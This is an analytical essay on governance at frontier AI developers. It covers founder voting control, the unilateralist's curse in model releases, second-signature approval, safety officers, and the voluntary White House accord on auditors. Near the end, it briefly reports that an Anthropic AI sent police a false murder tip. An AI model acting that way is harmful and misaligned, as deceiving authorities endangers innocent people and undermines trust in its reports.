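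If founders do make decisions more erratic, even a modest effect could make rare, large errors much more common. Suppose a disaster follows whenever a company's judgement is wrong by more than three standard deviations in the dangerous direction. If errors follow a bell curve, that happens about once in 740 decisions. If the spread were 22% wider, as Adams and colleagues found for share returns at founder-led companies, it would happen about once in 140. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether errors about safety follow a bell curve or vary as much as share returns do.

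### Share returns and accidents

A share price reflects harm to outsiders only if investors expect the company to pay for it, through the courts, regulation or lost customers. Even then, shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth.

Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice what the company earns. But even if the courts took everything the company has, its shareholders would lose only $2 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $2 billion and their expected net gain is about $3 billion. A board that served only those shareholders would approve the release, so sharing power more evenly inside the company would not solve this problem.

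Some of the corporate research concerns people outside the company. Borrowers were less likely to default on loans from mortgage lenders that paid their risk managers relatively well, and subprime lenders with powerful chief executives took more risk before the 2007 crisis. In both cases, the loans that hurt borrowers also tended to hurt the lender, so these findings are a poor guide to a developer that could profit from a risk falling mostly on others.

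Still, the same people often make both commercial and safety decisions. A chief executive who overestimates the returns from takeovers may also put too much trust in the results of a safety test. But a company can take commercial risks and still be careful about safety, just as an airline can open routes that may lose money without neglecting maintenance.

### Risks that investors can spread and the public cannot

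Shareholders have little reason to fear idiosyncratic risk, because they can hold shares in many companies. An investor who divides a fixed sum among five developers loses less if one fails. For the public, however, each additional developer is another possible source of catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 3% with one developer and 14% with five.

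Equal average harm is therefore not very reassuring. A developer that does $1 billion of damage every year causes the same average harm as one with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. Society can usually absorb the steady damage, compensate the victims and tighten the rules. A trillion-dollar disaster might overwhelm the insurers and governments that would have to pay for it, and any deaths it caused would be irreversible.

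The public also gains from unusually good decisions, such as a bold project that leads to new medicines. If one developer misses such an opportunity, a rival may take it a year or two later. People can die because of that delay, but society can recover from it more easily than from irreversible damage. Variability in decisions is therefore worse for the public than for investors, though not entirely bad.

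Even Gan's common limit maximises only the developers' joint payoff, so it leaves out losses to anyone else. A limit that also counted effects on the public would presumably be stricter, unless the benefits to customers outweighed the harm.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having several developers can make a harmful release more likely, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider cases where any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Each person judges the step's value with some error. If the step is harmful, most of them may see that, but it will still go ahead if one person is too optimistic about it.

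This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse in takeovers. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

If each of N people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking the step is good, then

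chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the step does one unit of harm and each person's error has a standard deviation of one unit, each person's chance of acting, p, is 16%. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Bostrom and colleagues treat each actor as a single decision-maker, but several executives may share a developer's decision. Suppose releasing a model would do one unit of net harm, each executive's estimate of the net benefit has an error with a standard deviation of one unit, and the company releases the model if the weighted average of the estimates is above zero. By the averaging formula used earlier, if five executives have equal weight and unrelated errors, the average's error has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the company wrongly releases the model 1.3% of the time. If the CEO has a weight of 0.8 and the other four split the rest equally,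 the standard deviation is 0.81 and the company wrongly releases the model 11% of the time.

If five developers face the same choice, the chance that at least one releases the model is 6% when executives have equal power and 43% when the CEO dominates.

These figures assume that errors are unrelated, which is unlikely because rival developers hire from one another, read the same research and run similar tests. The last two columns of the table assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two executives' errors, whether or not they work for the same company.

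| Who decides at each developer | One developer, unrelated errors | At least one of five, unrelated errors | One developer, shared errors | At least one of five, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal executives | 1.3% | 6% | 10% | 20% |
| CEO with a weight of 0.8 | 11% | 43% | 14% | 34% |
| CEO alone | 16% | 58% | 16% | 41% |

Five developers with dominant CEOs are seven times as likely to produce a harmful release as five with equally powerful executives if errors are unrelated, but only 1.7 times as likely if errors are shared.

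A bias that all executives share can do more damage than a dominant CEO. Even if executives have equal say and their errors are otherwise unrelated, the chance that at least one of five developers releases the model rises from 6% to 51% when commercial hopes lead every executive to overrate the release by half a unit. Giving colleagues more say would not remove this bias, but an outsider who did not share it might.

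The same spread of errors would also lead developers to withhold some good models. If releasing a model would do one unit of good, a developer with a dominant CEO would wrongly withhold it 11% of the time, compared with 1.3% for a developer whose executives have equal power. A single mistake would keep the model from the public if only one developer could build it, but if five developers had it, all five would have to make the same mistake, which would rarely happen.

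### Whether the curse applies to AI

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own argument that many people who defied majority opinion now look right. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential to authority, in which case the curse helped by offsetting that bias. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, defends unilateral action partly by pointing to their concession about history.

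Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher with a promising but doubtful drug molecule should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangerous ones. The curse matters most where society has no such protection. Armstrong expects this with unlikely disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three.

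By this reasoning, the danger depends partly on whether anyone can correct a mistaken release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, which other people can download, modify and run themselves.

Careful decision-makers can also correct for the curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another forum post, argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a rational agent should be. If possible initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and their values vary about as much as people's errors do, each of four people should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one unit.

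If all five developers with dominant CEOs adopted that threshold and their errors were unrelated, the chance of a harmful release in the earlier example would fall from 43% to about 3%. At least one developer would still release a model worth one unit 97% of the time. But each developer would withhold half of the models worth one unit, so none would have a commercial reason to adopt the threshold alone. Overconfident CEOs would also be the least likely to discount their own estimates.

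*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI and finds that the prospect of a worse disaster can lead a developer to move sooner rather than delay, provided that it trusts itself more than its rivals. Every developer can believe that it is the most trustworthy, though at most one can be right. A chief executive who overestimates his or her own judgement is more likely to believe this about the company he or she runs.

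A majority vote among the five developers would correct the curse without relying on anyone's modesty. In the example with dominant CEOs and unrelated errors, a majority would approve a harmful release about 1% of the time and block an equally beneficial one about as often. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. They reached agreement at a conference in Asilomar in February 1975, but they were not competing for customers. An agreement among AI developers to delay products could raise antitrust concerns. Gan notes that such concerns may already apply to the developers' joint meetings on safety standards.

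### The case for a secure founder

A founder whom investors cannot remove is free to refuse a profitable release. The Information reported that the extra votes for Anthropic's founders were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. The company says its structure is designed to put AI safety first.

A chief executive with extra votes and a small financial stake loses little by being cautious. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic before it listed its shares, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). If he refused a release worth $10 billion, the decision would cost him about $200 million and everyone else $9.8 billion. Investors with enough votes might replace a chief executive who did that. But the same small stake would also limit his losses from a bad project.

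A secure founder may also be more willing to release a model in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose AI can help both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Attackers need fewer steps than defenders, who must find a flaw, write and test a repair, and wait for users to install it. Releasing the model to both sides at once may therefore leave defenders no better off, while releasing it to defenders first gives them a head start.

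Anthropic took this approach with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public release. In the theoretical model, the developer weighs this benefit against the money it loses by waiting. A founder who can ignore impatient investors could wait longer, but nothing would require it.

The corporate evidence that powerful chief executives avoid risk gives this case only limited support. Gong and colleagues found less extreme reactions to powerful chief executives' acquisitions, and Pathan linked CEO power to less risk at banks. The usual explanations are that executives fear losing their jobs or wealth. Founders who hold most of the votes need not fear dismissal. Those who want to protect the value of their shares will avoid disasters that would ruin the company, but they may not avoid harm to other people.

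Anthropic's pause is more direct evidence that founders can choose caution despite its disadvantages. But it is only one case, and it does not show that founder control led to the pause, because Anthropic also has an independent trust and a legal duty to consider the public.

One developer's restraint may also achieve less than it appears to. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when three developers race. If one of them almost stops capability research, the others slow down only somewhat, and the chance falls to 57%. If a common rule holds all three to the same limit, the chance falls to 6%. Gan chose 75% as a high-end case, but the point holds as long as the others can keep racing.

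### Objections to founder control

Whitehead and Nash object that extra votes dismantle protections for shareholders "and society". They recognise that these votes shield founders from short-term market pressure, but think they weaken accountability too much. Their argument is strongest where shareholders and the public want the same thing, such as removing a dishonest chief executive. Where the two conflict, as in the example of the $2 trillion developer, giving shareholders more power could speed up a dangerous release.

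In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Altman worries about a handful of companies or people controlling AI. Altman also criticised people who would trade "a lot of liberty for safety", which Wheatley takes as a reference to Amodei, who wants more government regulation. Neither chief executive's position changes who approves releases at his own company.

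Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that employees with direct knowledge of the models fear executives will choose profit over safety. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely.

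This is a risk of letting a few people make the decisions, because the staff closest to the models may know things that executives underrate. But people who talk to reporters may be more alarmed than their colleagues, and two dozen sources cannot show how common the concern is. Disagreement also does not prove that executives are wrong.

Both companies told Mills that they might slow down. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might "hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. Anthropic announced its wider pause six days after the article appeared. The pause is evidence against the fear that its executives would always choose profit, though outsiders cannot tell whether employee pressure influenced them.

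### Who should approve a release

The case for sharing release authority is strongest for models that could do severe and irreversible harm. In the earlier example, a chief executive deciding alone approves a harmful release 16% of the time. If a second person must also approve, both approve it 2.5% of the time if their errors are unrelated, and 6% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The higher figure may be closer to the truth at Anthropic, where both signers are co-founders.

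Requiring a second signature would also block some beneficial releases. If two people with unrelated errors each had a veto, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of them would block a release that did one unit of good. With five people, the chance would be 58%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of excessive blocking as another form of the unilateralist's curse. It would make sense to require a second approval only for the most dangerous models, and to decide the rest by discussion and majority vote.

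Developers could also let a single senior person pause a release. A short delay usually does less harm than a mistaken release, and others could review the objection and overrule it. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release.

A second person's approval may come too late if it is required only at release. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Some employees want the companies to keep future models internal, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The approval requirement would therefore need to cover training and internal use as well, because a rule that applied only to public releases could encourage a developer to use a dangerous model privately.

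### Safety officers and outside auditors

Banks with strong risk officers tend to have smaller losses, which suggests giving safety officers at AI developers executive rank, good pay and influence over decisions. But a bank's risk officer has years of data on defaults, while a developer's safety officer may have to judge a danger that has never occurred. Executives can more easily dismiss a warning about such a danger, so the safety officer may need more protection than a bank's risk officer does.

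Protection for the risk officer could include direct access to the board and a rule that the chief executive cannot dismiss the officer alone. There is little evidence for these specific measures, because Ellul and Yerramilli's index did not measure whom the risk officer reports to. Founder-led companies may still need these measures more than others. Landier and colleagues found better results at companies where many executives had joined before the chief executive, but a founder who has run the company from the start has few or no such colleagues.

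Outside checks on developers are starting to appear. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

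The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will choose their own auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client. In a November article in Fortune, Avani Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm would presumably benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but that does not make her question less important.

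A board committee is also harder to keep independent at companies where the founder controls the votes. Musk and Zuckerberg can each replace directors who oppose them, so members of a committee at SpaceX or Meta depend on the founder for their seats even if they are formally independent of management.

Auditors also need a standard to judge against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently, so that outsiders can compare them. Until they do, an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company followed its own policy, even if that policy lets the chief executive approve a dangerous model. Some regulators already require developers to give their reasons for a release. A written record of those reasons and the safety staff's advice would show an auditor when and why an executive had overruled the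 staff.

Audits do not remove the incentive to hurry. In Gan's main example, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if developers did not offset part of the extra safety by racing faster. With the same 25% share and a common limit on research, it is 4%. Gan does not model how well audits work, so real audits might do better or worse than this.

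The government has already gone beyond the voluntary terms in one respect. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent the police a false tip about a murder, the White House said that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm were "not optional", according to VandeHei and Allen.

The changes after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act are the best corporate evidence that binding rules can restrain overconfident chief executives. But the main declines were in spending and exposure to market swings, while firm-specific risk barely fell. A similar law for AI developers might improve oversight without preventing a rare disaster. If a founder can replace every director and safety officer, preventing such a disaster would require someone outside the company with the power to see the evidence and stop the model.
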